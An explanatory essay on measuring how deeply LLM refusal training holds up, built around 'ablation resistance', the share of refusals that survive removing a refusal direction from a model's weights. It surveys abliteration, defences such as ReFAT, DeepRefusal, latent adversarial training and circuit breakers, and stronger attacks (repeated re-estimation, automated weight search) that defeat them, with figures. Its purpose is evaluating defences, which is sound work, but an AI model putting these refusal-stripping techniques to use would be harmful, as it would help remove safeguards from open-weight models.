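# Ablation resistance as a measure of safety depth, and how training for it can defeat the measure

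## What ablation resistance measures and why it is read as depth

Companies train chat models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma in stages. A long first stage on very large amounts of text gives the model knowledge and fluency, and much shorter later stages teach it to follow instructions and to refuse requests that could help someone do harm. Many of these companies then publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so anyone can download and alter them. In 2024 researchers found that refusing depends on a single direction in the model's internal state, and they erased it. This small change removed most refusals and left the model otherwise working about as well as before. Erasing the direction is called directional ablation, or abliteration when the change is made permanent in the weights.

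The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly available models, grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026, according to NPR's reporting in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Some of the demand is legitimate, including from security researchers, but the same story describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites a broader audit by Bahrad Sokhansanj, which counted more than 8,600 models with modified safety behaviour and found that abliterated versions complied with roughly 74 to 80% of unsafe prompts.

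A developer about to publish a model's weights has good reason to ask how much of the model's refusal behavior would survive ablation. The share that survives is the model's ablation resistance. Many researchers read high resistance as a sign that safety training went deep, and some now train models to have it.

### The refusal direction and how ablation removes it

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer of the network reads from and adds to. The values in this list at a given layer and token are called activations. A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, so activations can extend more or less far in a given direction. Much research on the insides of models relies on the observation that a concept often corresponds to one such direction,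 and that the concept is more strongly present when the activations extend further along it.

The standard way to estimate the direction for refusal is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and averages the activations, does the same with harmless prompts, and subtracts the second average from the first. Dividing the result by its own length gives a vector r of length one, the refusal direction. For any activation x, the product r·x measures how far x reaches along r. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that much:

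x' = x − r(r·x)

Suppose a toy model's residual stream has three numbers instead of several thousand, and its activations average (4, 3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, −1, 1) on harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4, 0), by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new harmful prompt with activations x = (5, 5, 2) has a component along r of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, whereas the average harmless prompt has −0.2. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.2, 5.6, 0) and leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose component along r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Later layers that use this component to trigger refusal now receive about the same value as on a harmless prompt. The third number is still 2 because ablation doesn't change anything at right angles to r, which is why it can spare most of the model's other behavior.

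### The evidence of 2024

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made ablation a standard test. The researchers studied 13 openly available chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Some families had learned to refuse through preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons between better and worse answers, and others through plain fine-tuning on examples. For each model, the researchers computed a difference in means at every layer for each of the last few tokens before the reply, which produced many candidate vectors. They chose the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, while disturbing other behaviour least.

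They then ran two tests on new prompts. To see whether the direction is necessary for refusal, they removed it at all layers and all tokens while the models answered 100 harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all of these before, but now they refused fewer and gave some unsafe answers. To see whether the direction is sufficient, they added it to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

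Arditi and colleagues also proved that editing every weight matrix that writes into the residual stream, so that it can no longer write along r, has the same effect as intervening on the activations. The edit has little effect on ability. For the largest model of each family, scores on three common tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Only on TruthfulQA did accuracy fall for every one of these models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test covers misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and its questions are close to what models refuse.

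"Necessary" here means only that these models, as their developers left them, could not refuse without this direction. The experiment did not test whether a model could learn to refuse without it. The researchers called their result an existence proof. They said their method of extracting the direction was probably not the best one, left open whether larger or proprietary models behave the same way, and acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

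Later work has confirmed the core of this finding. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed the refusal direction from four models. Attack success, the percentage of harmful requests that a judge marks as answered, rose sharply in all of them. They accept the more recent view that refusal involves several directions, but observe that removing one is still enough to suppress refusal.

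### From an attack to a score

Turning the attack into a measurement takes two numbers: attack success before ablation, A₀, and after it, A₁, both in per cent. What remains of the model's original non-compliance is

ablation resistance = (100 − A₁) / (100 − A₀)

A model scores 0% if it answers every harmful request after ablation and 100% if ablation has no effect on it. Muhamed and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without any added defence, answered 3.8% of harmful requests before ablation and 85.1% after. Its resistance is therefore 14.9 / 96.2, or about 15%. The 85.1% is an average of four runs (two versions of the attack on each of two sets of harmful prompts). The individual runs give scores between 13% and 17%, so a difference of two or three points between models means very little.

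The same paper has figures for five more undefended models, from which the score follows in the same way.

| Undefended model | Attack success before ablation (%) | Attack success after ablation (%) | Ablation resistance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8 | 85.1 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 90.7 | 10 |
| GLM-4-9B | 26.1 | 87.0 | 18 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 27.0 | 84.9 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6 | 86.3 | 23 |
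| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 66.5 | 34 |

Mistral-7B scores higher than Llama-3 even though it answers ten times as many harmful requests before ablation and slightly more after. It scores higher because it refused fewer harmful requests to begin with, so ablation had fewer refusals to remove. A ratio like this is only informative alongside the two numbers used to calculate it.

The numerator and the denominator both count every response that a judge does not mark as a harmful answer, not only refusals. A model that produces gibberish after ablation therefore scores the same as one that refuses, so Muhamed and colleagues measure the quality of ordinary conversation as well as attack success.

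A third difficulty, already visible in the 2024 results, is that the same ablation of the same weights can give different scores depending on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited Llama-2 70B with and without the model's default system prompt. It answered 4.4% of harmful requests with the prompt and 62.9% without it. The unedited model, tested with the prompt, had answered none. Ablation resistance is therefore about 96% with the prompt and, if the baseline stays at zero, about 37% without it. An attacker who holds the weights can leave the prompt out, so the lower figure is the one that matters, but an evaluator who followed the benchmark's default would have reported the higher one.

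The score is still useful. It is easy to obtain, needs no examples of harmful answers, and applies to any model with open weights. Researchers also use the refusal that remains after ablation to compare models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), for example, compares newer releases with their predecessors this way.

### How resistance came to stand for depth

The idea that safety training can be shallow is older than the ablation test. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trace the term to Qi and others, who used it to mean that the safeguard depends on the first few tokens of the reply. If an attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, the model tends to continue it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, reproduced the effect with 100 harmful instructions and found that attacks succeeded more often when the harmful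 opening was longer. The word later acquired a second sense, as researchers found safety behaviour concentrated in a few parts of the model. Nguyen and colleagues list findings of 50 attention heads in Llama models, of 5% of neurons with over 90% of the causal effect, and most recently of one neuron whose manipulation was enough to change the behaviour. A single refusal direction is another example of such concentration.

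For someone deciding whether to trust a safeguard, both senses stand in for a more practical one. In this sense, safety depth is how far safe behaviour persists under interventions that its training did not include, such as weight edits, further training and attacks that nobody has yet invented. Developers would like to know this before publishing weights, but nobody can measure it directly because the possible interventions are endless, so they want a proxy.

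Ablation resistance is a plausible measure of safety depth. Coalson and Hong compared harmful prompts with versions reworded using six different jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get past refusal. All six weakened the refusal direction in the activations in most cases, by up to 83%. If different jailbreaks work by suppressing the same internal signal, then deleting that signal outright, as ablation does, is a fair simulation of the worst a jailbreak could do. Xie and colleagues make this argument. They count weakness to ablation among the signs that current training is superficial, and they present a method that makes models refuse despite ablation as a route to "deep and robust safety alignment". In a footnote, they exclude jailbreaking by fine-tuning from the paper's scope.

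Written out, the reasoning behind such claims has three parts:

1. Shallow refusal sits in one direction.
2. If a model stops refusing once that direction is gone, its refusal was shallow.
3. So if a model goes on refusing, its refusal is deep.

The claim about models that stop refusing is fairly secure if it is limited to refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, points out that locating refusal in a few components shows that some refusal behaviour is modular, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added to an otherwise indifferent model. Even within that limit, the claim does not cover models that keep refusing after ablation. Their safety may be deep, or the ablation may have targeted the wrong components.

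A defender of the inference can reply that the premise about one direction closes the gap. If refusal were shallow, it would depend on one direction, and ablating that direction would stop the refusals. They did not stop, so refusal is not shallow. This argument is valid, but it assumes that the evaluator removed the direction on which refusal depends. In the toy model, refusal depends on r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the harmful prompt has a reach of 7 along r. If the evaluator wrongly estimates the direction as (0, 0, 1), ablation turns (5, 5, 2) into (5, 5, 0). The reach along r is still 7, so the model refuses exactly as before and scores 100%, although its refusal mechanism is just as shallow. Because the score depends on how good the estimate is, a clumsy evaluator will find more resistance than a skilled one.

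The premise about one direction is itself doubtful. Refusal that occupies three or four directions survives the loss of one and may still fall to an attacker who removes four. Nor does spreading refusal over many components guarantee sturdy behaviour. In Gemma-2-9B, Nguyen and colleagues found that two different training methods, supervised fine-tuning and a form of preference optimisation, both produced refusal that was spread evenly and redundantly over the components they examined. On a set of adversarial prompts the model from fine-tuning nevertheless answered 44.2%, and the model from preference optimisation 3.4%. (The spread may account for something else: both models refused about a third of harmless prompts that merely look harmful.)

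Even with better estimates, ablation resistance would be evidence of depth only if training did not include ablation, because depth concerns interventions that training left out. Developers of the 2024 chat models had no reason to prepare for ablation, so if a model had withstood it, that would have been real evidence of depth, though only for one intervention among many. Once a developer trains a model to withstand ablation, its resistance shows only that this training worked. This matters in practice because developers can raise the score by training for it.

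### Goodhart's law in four forms

Goodhart's law describes what happens to indicators under this sort of pressure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a regularity seen in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Either wording covers several distinct mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four.

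Regressional failure comes from noise, because choosing the highest score also favors errors that happened to raise the score. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the highest ablation resistance, part of that version's lead will come from chance in the prompts and the judge, and the lead should shrink on new prompts.

Extremal failure occurs when scores fall outside the range in which people have observed the link between measure and goal. The undefended models in the table score between 10% and 34%, and any relation between score and depth in that range may not hold for a model that scores 98%.

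Causal failure occurs when intervening to raise a measure breaks or changes its connection with the goal. For example, a developer can train a model with its refusal direction switched off until it refuses anyway. This directly raises the model's ablation resistance, but fine-tuning may still remove its refusals as easily as before.

Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own aims. For example, if a hosting site prominently features models that resist ablation, a developer who wants to be featured can build a model that makes the site's estimate of the direction to ablate inaccurate but is otherwise no safer.

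These failures need different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable with any inexact measure, though using more prompts and more judges will reduce it. That won't help with the other three, because a score can be perfectly reproducible and still no longer track depth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further stops helping the true goal, and strong when it damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Under the weak form, models with higher ablation resistance would be no deeper in their safety, and under the strong form they would be easier to break by other means. Developers can't tell from theory alone which form they face, so they need to test the same models in other ways.

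### The kinds of test

Research on this subject commonly uses five classes of test, and each assumes something different about where refusal is located or what resources the attacker has.

- Single direction: the evaluator estimates one refusal direction and removes it, on the assumption that refusal depends on it.
- Re-estimation: the evaluator computes the direction afresh on the defended model, once or repeatedly, in case the defence has moved it.
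- Several directions: the evaluator removes a small set of directions together, in case refusal has more than one to rely on.
- Automated weight search: a program tries many weight edits and keeps the one that removes most refusal, with little need to know in advance where refusal sits.
- Fine-tuning: the evaluator trains the model further on harmful examples, which takes data and computing power but no theory of refusal.

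Few papers run all five. Muhamed and colleagues include repeated re-estimation and an automated search, and explicitly exclude an attacker who fine-tunes. On an undefended model, an automated search does little better than an attack on a single direction. It raises attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 85.1% to 88.7%, so the model's resistance is 12% instead of 15%. An evaluator who had seen only undefended models could reasonably conclude that one test is enough.

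## Training refusal to survive ablation

The most direct way to raise a model's ablation resistance is to train it to refuse while ablated. This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training so that it learns to withstand the attack. Adversarial training usually takes a lot of compute for language models, because every training step needs a fresh attack and the search for one good jailbreak prompt can take thousands of runs of the model. Ablation needs no search, because developers can find the refusal direction by averaging some activations. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReFAT, a method that uses ablation as the attack to reduce the compute needed.

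### ReFAT

They too treat ablation as a stand-in for jailbreaks, and they tested the idea on four kinds of successful jailbreaks in three models. When they restored the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful prompts, the attacks largely stopped working.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current model on a small random sample of harmful and harmless requests and compute the difference in means at each layer.
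2. About half the time, remove these directions from the activations on harmful requests, in most of the layers.
3. Adjust the weights so that a refusal becomes more likely even with the directions gone. Alongside this, train on harmless requests with helpful answers, with nothing removed.
4. After a few rounds, estimate the directions again, because training has changed the weights and may have moved them.

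The method uses ablation during training but not when the finished model is in use. It needs about 1.5 times as many forward passes (runs of the model on an input) as ordinary fine-tuning. R2D2, an older defence that searches for jailbreak prompts during training, needs more than 2,500 times as many.

The training doesn't specify what the model should use in place of the missing direction. In the three-number model from the previous section, suppose the third number is 1 for all harmless prompts, 3 for half of the harmful prompts and −1 for the other half. It still averages 1 across harmful prompts, so the estimated direction is still (0.6, 0.8, 0) and ablation doesn't change the third number. A later layer could learn to trigger refusal whenever that number is far from 1, and the model would then score 100%. But that layer has to write its own signal into the residual stream, where harmful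 and harmless prompts would again differ on average. An attacker who removes the first direction and then estimates again can find the new difference and remove that too.

Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT cut attack success under ablation from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B, and from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B. Training Llama-3-8B on the same refusals without ablation only lowered attack success to 50.8%, so the ablation during training accounts for nearly all of the gain on that model.

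Llama-3-8B's ablation resistance rose from 52% to 97%. The starting figure is much higher than the 15% that Muhamed and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, measured for the same undefended model. The two groups used different prompts and different versions of ablation. Yu and colleagues replaced the component along the refusal direction with its average on harmless prompts, because they found that setting it to zero degraded the model's performance. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for identical weights.

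The jailbreak results are better evidence of depth than the 97%, because none of the jailbreaks appeared in the training data. The success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works, fell from 29.9% to 11.5% on Llama-3-8B. The success rate of GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters, fell from 27.1% to 13.3%. The GCG prompts that still worked often pushed the model into Italian or slang, and the researchers suggest estimating the refusal direction from more varied language.

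### DeepRefusal

Xie and colleagues also ablate during training, but they estimate one direction beforehand and keep it fixed. They choose at random whether to remove it at each layer and token, so the model has to refuse from many different partly ablated states. They also add examples in which the reply begins with the start of a harmful answer, and the model has to refuse from there. They call the method DeepRefusal and claim that it reduces attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

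Two of the six attacks are ablations, one using the defended model's own direction and one using the original model's. The other four are handwritten jailbreak templates, requests disguised as programming tasks, GCG, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the answer. On Llama-3-8B, none of them succeeded more than 2% of the time after training, and the success rate of ablation with the model's own direction fell from 92.5% to 0.2%. The researchers then tried three other ways of constructing the direction, and the best reached 1.3%. They did not try repeatedly re-estimating the direction or using an automated weight search.

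Results on other models were less consistent. On Mistral-7B, the disguised programming tasks still succeeded 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5%. On Llama-2-7B, ablation with the model's own refusal direction succeeded 36.9% of the time.

In the paper, a version of Llama-3-8B trained without the harmful openings had 100% ablation resistance, because ablation with its own refusal direction never succeeded. However, when the attacker supplied the first words of the answer, the model complied 83.7% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the undefended model. Its refusal was still shallow in the original sense of the term, despite perfect ablation resistance. Full DeepRefusal reduces compliance under prefilling to 0.4% because its training includes prefilled answers.

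Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and ablation then succeeded 75.8% of the time. They found the recomputed directions unstable. Since Yu and colleagues got 10.4% with ReFAT on the same base model, the high success rate may be due to how the two ideas were combined rather than to recomputing the direction.

### Stronger attacks on ReFAT

In September 2026 Muhamed and colleagues attacked a published ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with methods that its training had not simulated. They did not test DeepRefusal. They were proposing a rival defence, so they had a reason to want older ones to fail. But on ordinary ablation they reported 4.4% for ReFAT, which is better than the 10.4% its inventors reported.

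The ReFAT model answered none of the harmful requests before any attack, so its resistance is 100 minus attack success. For the undefended model, the calculation uses a starting attack success of 3.8%, or 2% in the re-estimation test, which used one judge instead of three.

| Model | Attack | Attack success (%) | Ablation resistance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Standard ablation | 85.1 | 15 |
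| Undefended | Repeated re-estimation, worst round | 73 | 28 |
| Undefended | Automated weight search | 88.7 | 12 |
| ReFAT | Standard ablation | 4.4 | 96 |
| ReFAT | Repeated re-estimation, worst round | 60 | 40 |
| ReFAT | Automated weight search | 85.3 | 15 |

ReFAT lowered the weight search's attack success rate by 3.4 percentage points. This difference may be noise, since Muhamed and colleagues found that repeating a search with a different random seed changes the result by about 3 points in either direction. Although the ReFAT model scores 96% on the usual test, the weight search removes its refusals about as easily as those of an undefended model.

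This result also counts against the theory behind ReFAT. Yu and colleagues had argued that removing the refusal direction comes close to the worst change anyone could make to the activations. To test this, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random ones and found that, when taken from the last few layers, it was among the most damaging. But a residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and most random directions in it have little to do with refusal. The comparison therefore shows that the refusal direction matters, but many other changes could still do more damage.

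Re-estimation took longer to work. Attack success stayed at or below 9% through the first six rounds, then jumped to 60% in the seventh. An evaluator who stopped after six rounds would have reported a resistance of at least 91%. Eight rounds take about 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so evaluators have little reason to stop early.

ReFAT also made the model refuse more harmless questions. Muhamed and colleagues tested this with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The undefended model fully answered 94.8% of them, compared with 60.4% for the ReFAT model. In the original ReFAT paper, Yu and colleagues had reported 97.6% on 100 XSTest questions, after including the other 150 in the training data. The groups used different judges, and Muhamed and colleagues counted partial refusals as refusals, but scoring alone seems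 unlikely to explain a gap of 37 points. The two groups may also have tested different weights.

On MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, the ReFAT model scored 7.37 before any attack, and the undefended model scored 7.89. After one round of ablation, the ReFAT model's score fell to 2.46, while the undefended model's fell only to 7.47. So some of the responses in ReFAT's 96% are probably gibberish rather than refusals.

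This breakdown is arguably useful to a defender, because an attacker gains less from a model in that condition. In the seventh round, when 60% of harmful requests succeeded, the conversation score was 3.46. The weight search undermines this defence too. Muhamed and colleagues flagged searches that greatly changed a model's outputs on harmless prompts, but not the one that broke ReFAT. However, they didn't measure conversation quality after the search, so the stripped model's quality remains uncertain.

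### Latent adversarial training and the choice of direction

Stephen Casper and others proposed latent adversarial training (LAT) in 2024. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to the model's activations that make it misbehave, and the model learns to behave well despite them. The search doesn't assume a refusal direction, and the changes can point anywhere, so one might expect LAT to spread refusal over many directions, leaving no single one to ablate.

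Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found the opposite in Llama-2-7B, where LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions. They compared the original chat model with a LAT version and with a version whose training had perturbed only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. For each model, they computed the difference in activations within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation among these differences in the LAT model, 54% in the original model and 49% in the embedding version.

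They then ablated each model's own direction and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. The LAT model refused 16.9%, the original 20.4% and the embedding version 38.1%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to ablation of its own direction. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap, so a more cautious reading is that LAT did not help here.

When the researchers instead removed the direction estimated on the original model, the LAT model held up better than the original did. The LAT model can therefore look robust or weak depending on which model the evaluator used to estimate the direction. The direction from the LAT model was also the most effective against all three models. The researchers studied a single small model and one kind of ablation, and they describe LAT's advantage against directions from other models as marginal.

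The gap is much larger in the DeepRefusal results. On Llama-2-7B, the defended model's resistance was 100% against the original model's direction, which had no effect, but 63% against its own. Xie and colleagues also trained a version of Llama-3-8B with the direction removed less often. Attacks on that version succeeded 11.1% of the time with the original model's direction and 73.5% with its own. Anyone with the weights can estimate a model's own direction in minutes, so a test that uses only the original model's direction is weaker than a likely attack.

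The test should still include the foreign direction. Xie and colleagues also attacked a Llama-3-8B defended with circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own activations on harmful requests. Attacks using the defended model's own direction succeeded 1.2% of the time, while those using the original model's direction succeeded 48.0% of the time. An attacker can try both, so resistance should be measured against the more successful attack.

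In the 2026 retest, LAT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, like ReFAT, resisted standard ablation much better than the weight search. Muhamed and colleagues measured attack success of 6.8% under standard ablation and 82.3% under the weight search, for resistance scores of 93% and 18%. They did not test it with repeated re-estimation. The model fully answered only 20.8% of the harmless XSTest questions, so much of its 93% score may come from refusing most requests, harmful or not.

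Other groups got quite different results for LAT on the same base model with ordinary ablation. Yu and colleagues found 45.0% attack success, and Xie and colleagues found 91.0%. The resistance of Llama-3-8B with LAT is therefore 93%, 57% or 9%, depending on the paper. Yu and colleagues also found that the model answered 98.0% of their harmless questions. Different versions of the weights or different prompt formatting could explain both disagreements, but none of the papers establishes the cause. Until the cause is known, published LAT scores are close to useless for ranking models.

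Muhamed and colleagues trained their own LAT versions of other models, and some became unusable. Their LAT version of Yi-1.5-9B resisted ablation perfectly, but it scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible score, and fully answered only 0.4% of harmless questions.

### Would training on more attacks help?

A supporter of adversarial training can accept all of these results and blame the choice of training attacks. ReFAT training used one kind of ablation and made models good at resisting it, so on this view developers should also train against re-estimation, weight edits and whatever else attackers use. DeepRefusal supports this view, since adding harmful openings fixed the weakness they were meant to fix.

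RepBend is stronger evidence that training can produce a model that withstands a weight search without refusing everything. This defence trains a model to change its activations on harmful requests while preserving those on harmless ones. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Muhamed and colleagues found that the weight search succeeded against it only 1.3% of the time, and that the model fully answered 98.4% of the harmless questions.

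Repeated re-estimation overcame the same RepBend model's defense, and attacks succeeded 58% of the time in the worst round. The method also didn't transfer reliably to other models. When Muhamed and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B, standard ablation succeeded 81.0% of the time, and resistance was 23%, the same as the undefended model's. They tried only a few settings when training this version, so RepBend's own developers might do better.

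Computing time is a further obstacle. ReFAT adds little computation because estimating a direction takes only a few extra forward passes. One automated weight search takes 30 to 60 minutes on a single processor, about as long as all of DeepRefusal's training on the same type of processor. Developers can't run such a search at every training step, so they would need a quick approximation to it, and ReFAT's ablation was itself meant as a quick approximation to the worst attack. Using more computation for the search doesn't guarantee wider protection either. Despite using thousands of forward passes, R2D2 still left Llama-3-8B with 43.9% attack success under ablation in tests by Yu and colleagues.

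Heavier training can also make a model less useful. When Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every opportunity during training instead of half the time, refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose from 28.5% to 49.5%. Resistance to ablation was already near its maximum at the lower rate.

How much a broader set would help depends on whether training against some attacks protects against others, and the evidence is mixed. In the retest, ReFAT reduced PAIR's success rate from 55.1% to 30.0%, although its training had not included PAIR. It did not help against GCG, which succeeded 30.6% of the time, compared with 27.7% on the undefended model. Yu and colleagues, however, had found that ReFAT halved GCG's success rate.

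A developer has good reason to train against every public attack the budget allows, because many people who strip refusals from models use ready-made tools. But if a developer trains against ten attacks and the model withstands all ten, an evaluator who wants to know how deep its safety goes still needs to test it with an attack that wasn't used in training.

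## Spreading refusal over more words and more directions

Some developers train a model without ablation so that its decision to refuse does not depend entirely on one direction. If the model then withstands ablation, its score is better evidence of depth than a ReFAT model's score, because the training did not include the attack.

### Longer refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opens with "I cannot provide" whether the user asks about phishing or intercepting Wi-Fi traffic. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity makes the refusal direction easy to find, and in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* they trained models to refuse at greater length.

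Their reasoning depends on where attackers average the activations, which is usually at the end of the prompt, just before the model generates the first word of its reply. If refusals always start with the same word and helpful answers never do, that word determines whether the model refuses, so activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ sharply at that point. A refusal that opens with a few neutral sentences about the topic starts much like a helpful answer. The decision to refuse can then happen later in the reply, so the averages capture less of it.

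The researchers had GPT-4o write refusals of this kind for 4,289 harmful prompts from four public collections. Each has a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. A request for phishing techniques, for example, gets a description of email spoofing, the refusal, and then an explanation of the damage phishing does. The researchers added 5,711 harmless instructions with ordinary answers and fine-tuned three small models on the combined set.

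They then computed new directions for each model, tried candidates from different layers and token positions, and kept the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of responses coherent. The table shows results on 550 harmful questions and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Refusals before ablation (%) | Refusals after (%) | Coherent responses after (%) | MMLU before | MMLU after |
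|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, extended refusal | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusal | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusal | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

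Refusals fell by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by less than 10 in the retrained ones. Ablation resistance rose from 15–21% to 91–97%.

Incoherent output explains little of this. The judge sorted responses into safe and unsafe, so it may have counted some gibberish as refusal. But even if every incoherent response from the ablated Llama-2 model was wrongly counted as a refusal, about 82% of its responses were real refusals. A second judge, the safety classifier Llama Guard, also rated 89 to 95% of the retrained models' responses as safe after ablation.

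It is less clear that the length of the refusals caused the gain. The researchers did not train a comparison model on the same prompts with short refusals, so some of the gain could come from extra refusal training of any kind. Yu and colleagues ran a similar control for ReFAT and found that extra refusals alone barely helped. This makes length the more likely cause, though they used a different model and different data.

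Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-2-7B, the distance was a third smaller in the retrained model than in the original, as expected if the signal before the reply had weakened. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it hardly changed (75 against 76), yet that model resisted ablation best. Ablation also reduced the distance less in the retrained models than in the originals, and they conclude that refusal now occupies many dimensions. The same pattern would appear if refusal still occupied one or two directions and the evaluators had removed the wrong one.

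Stronger attacks could distinguish between these explanations, but every attack in the paper removed one direction at a time. The researchers did not re-estimate the direction repeatedly, remove several directions together, run an automated weight search or fine-tune on harmful examples. They also did not test prefilling, which a model that has learned to refuse after several neutral sentences might resist well. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later compared seven defences under five attacks, but did not include extended refusal. They point out that the evaluation of extended refusal relied on the same kind of average as the original attack.

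### A model with three refusal directions

To see what refusal in several directions could achieve, suppose a model distinguishes three kinds of harmful request (weapons, fraud and hacking) and represents each along its own direction, perpendicular to the other two. Weapons prompts have activations (6, 0, 0), fraud prompts (0, 6, 0), hacking prompts (0, 0, 6) and harmless prompts (0, 0, 0). A later layer triggers refusal whenever any of the three numbers reaches 3.

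An evaluator who uses the same number of prompts of each kind finds a difference in means of (2, 2, 2). Dividing this by its length, about 3.46, gives an r of roughly (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). A weapons prompt has a component of about 3.46 along r, so ablation subtracts (2, 2, 2) and leaves (4, −2, −2). The first number is still above 3, so the model refuses. The same happens with fraud and hacking prompts, so ablation resistance is 100%.

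Computing the average again at this layer doesn't help, because the three kinds of harmful prompt are now at (4, −2, −2), (−2, 4, −2) and (−2, −2, 4), which average to zero, just like the harmless prompts. But an evaluator who averages the original model's activations separately for each kind finds (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6). Removing all three directions leaves every harmful prompt at zero, and resistance falls from 100% to 0%.

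Repeated re-estimation is more likely to work on real models than in this case. The layer that detects the 4 has to write its result into the residual stream, and if it writes the same signal for weapons, fraud and hacking, an average taken at a later layer will reveal that signal.

Now suppose the model writes three copies of one signal, so that every harmful prompt has activations (6, 6, 6). The difference in means is now (6, 6, 6), and removing that one direction takes all three numbers to zero, even though each number alone was twice what refusal requires. Copies that always rise and fall together lie on a single line, so they count as one direction however many parts of the model carry them. Muhamed and colleagues note that the decoy signals in their own defence need not add any strong new direction if they vary together.

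Ablation acts on every token, so spreading a refusal over fifty words adds no directions if all fifty depend on the same one. The longer refusal is then harder to ablate only if that direction has become harder to estimate.

### Circuit breakers

Andy Zou and others introduced circuit breakers, also known as representation rerouting, in 2024. The training pushes the model's activations on harmful content at right angles to their original direction and keeps its activations on harmless content in place. It targets the harmful answer rather than the refusal. If the model starts to comply, the redirected activations should make its answer incoherent, so removing the refusal direction should not be enough to get a useful answer.

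Results from standard ablation of a published Llama-3-8B-Instruct version support this. Muhamed and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.1%, the lowest of the six trained defences they compared. The automated weight search reached 24.0%, still far below its success rate on the undefended model. But under repeated re-estimation, attack success rose to 75% in the worst round, about the same as for the undefended model. After eight rounds the model still scored 5.90 out of 10 for conversation, down from 7.73, so an attacker would have a usable model.

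With ReFAT, by contrast, the weight search did better than re-estimation. An evaluator who adds only one stronger attack to the standard test could easily choose the one that the model happens to withstand.

Muhamed and colleagues also trained circuit breakers into five other models, trying three to five settings for each. The resistance values in this table are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Undefended: attack success after ablation (%) | Circuit breakers: before ablation (%) | Circuit breakers: after ablation (%) | Circuit breakers: ablation resistance (%) |
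|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 85.1 | 11.3 | 1.1 | 111 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 | 50.3 | 0.0 | 201 |
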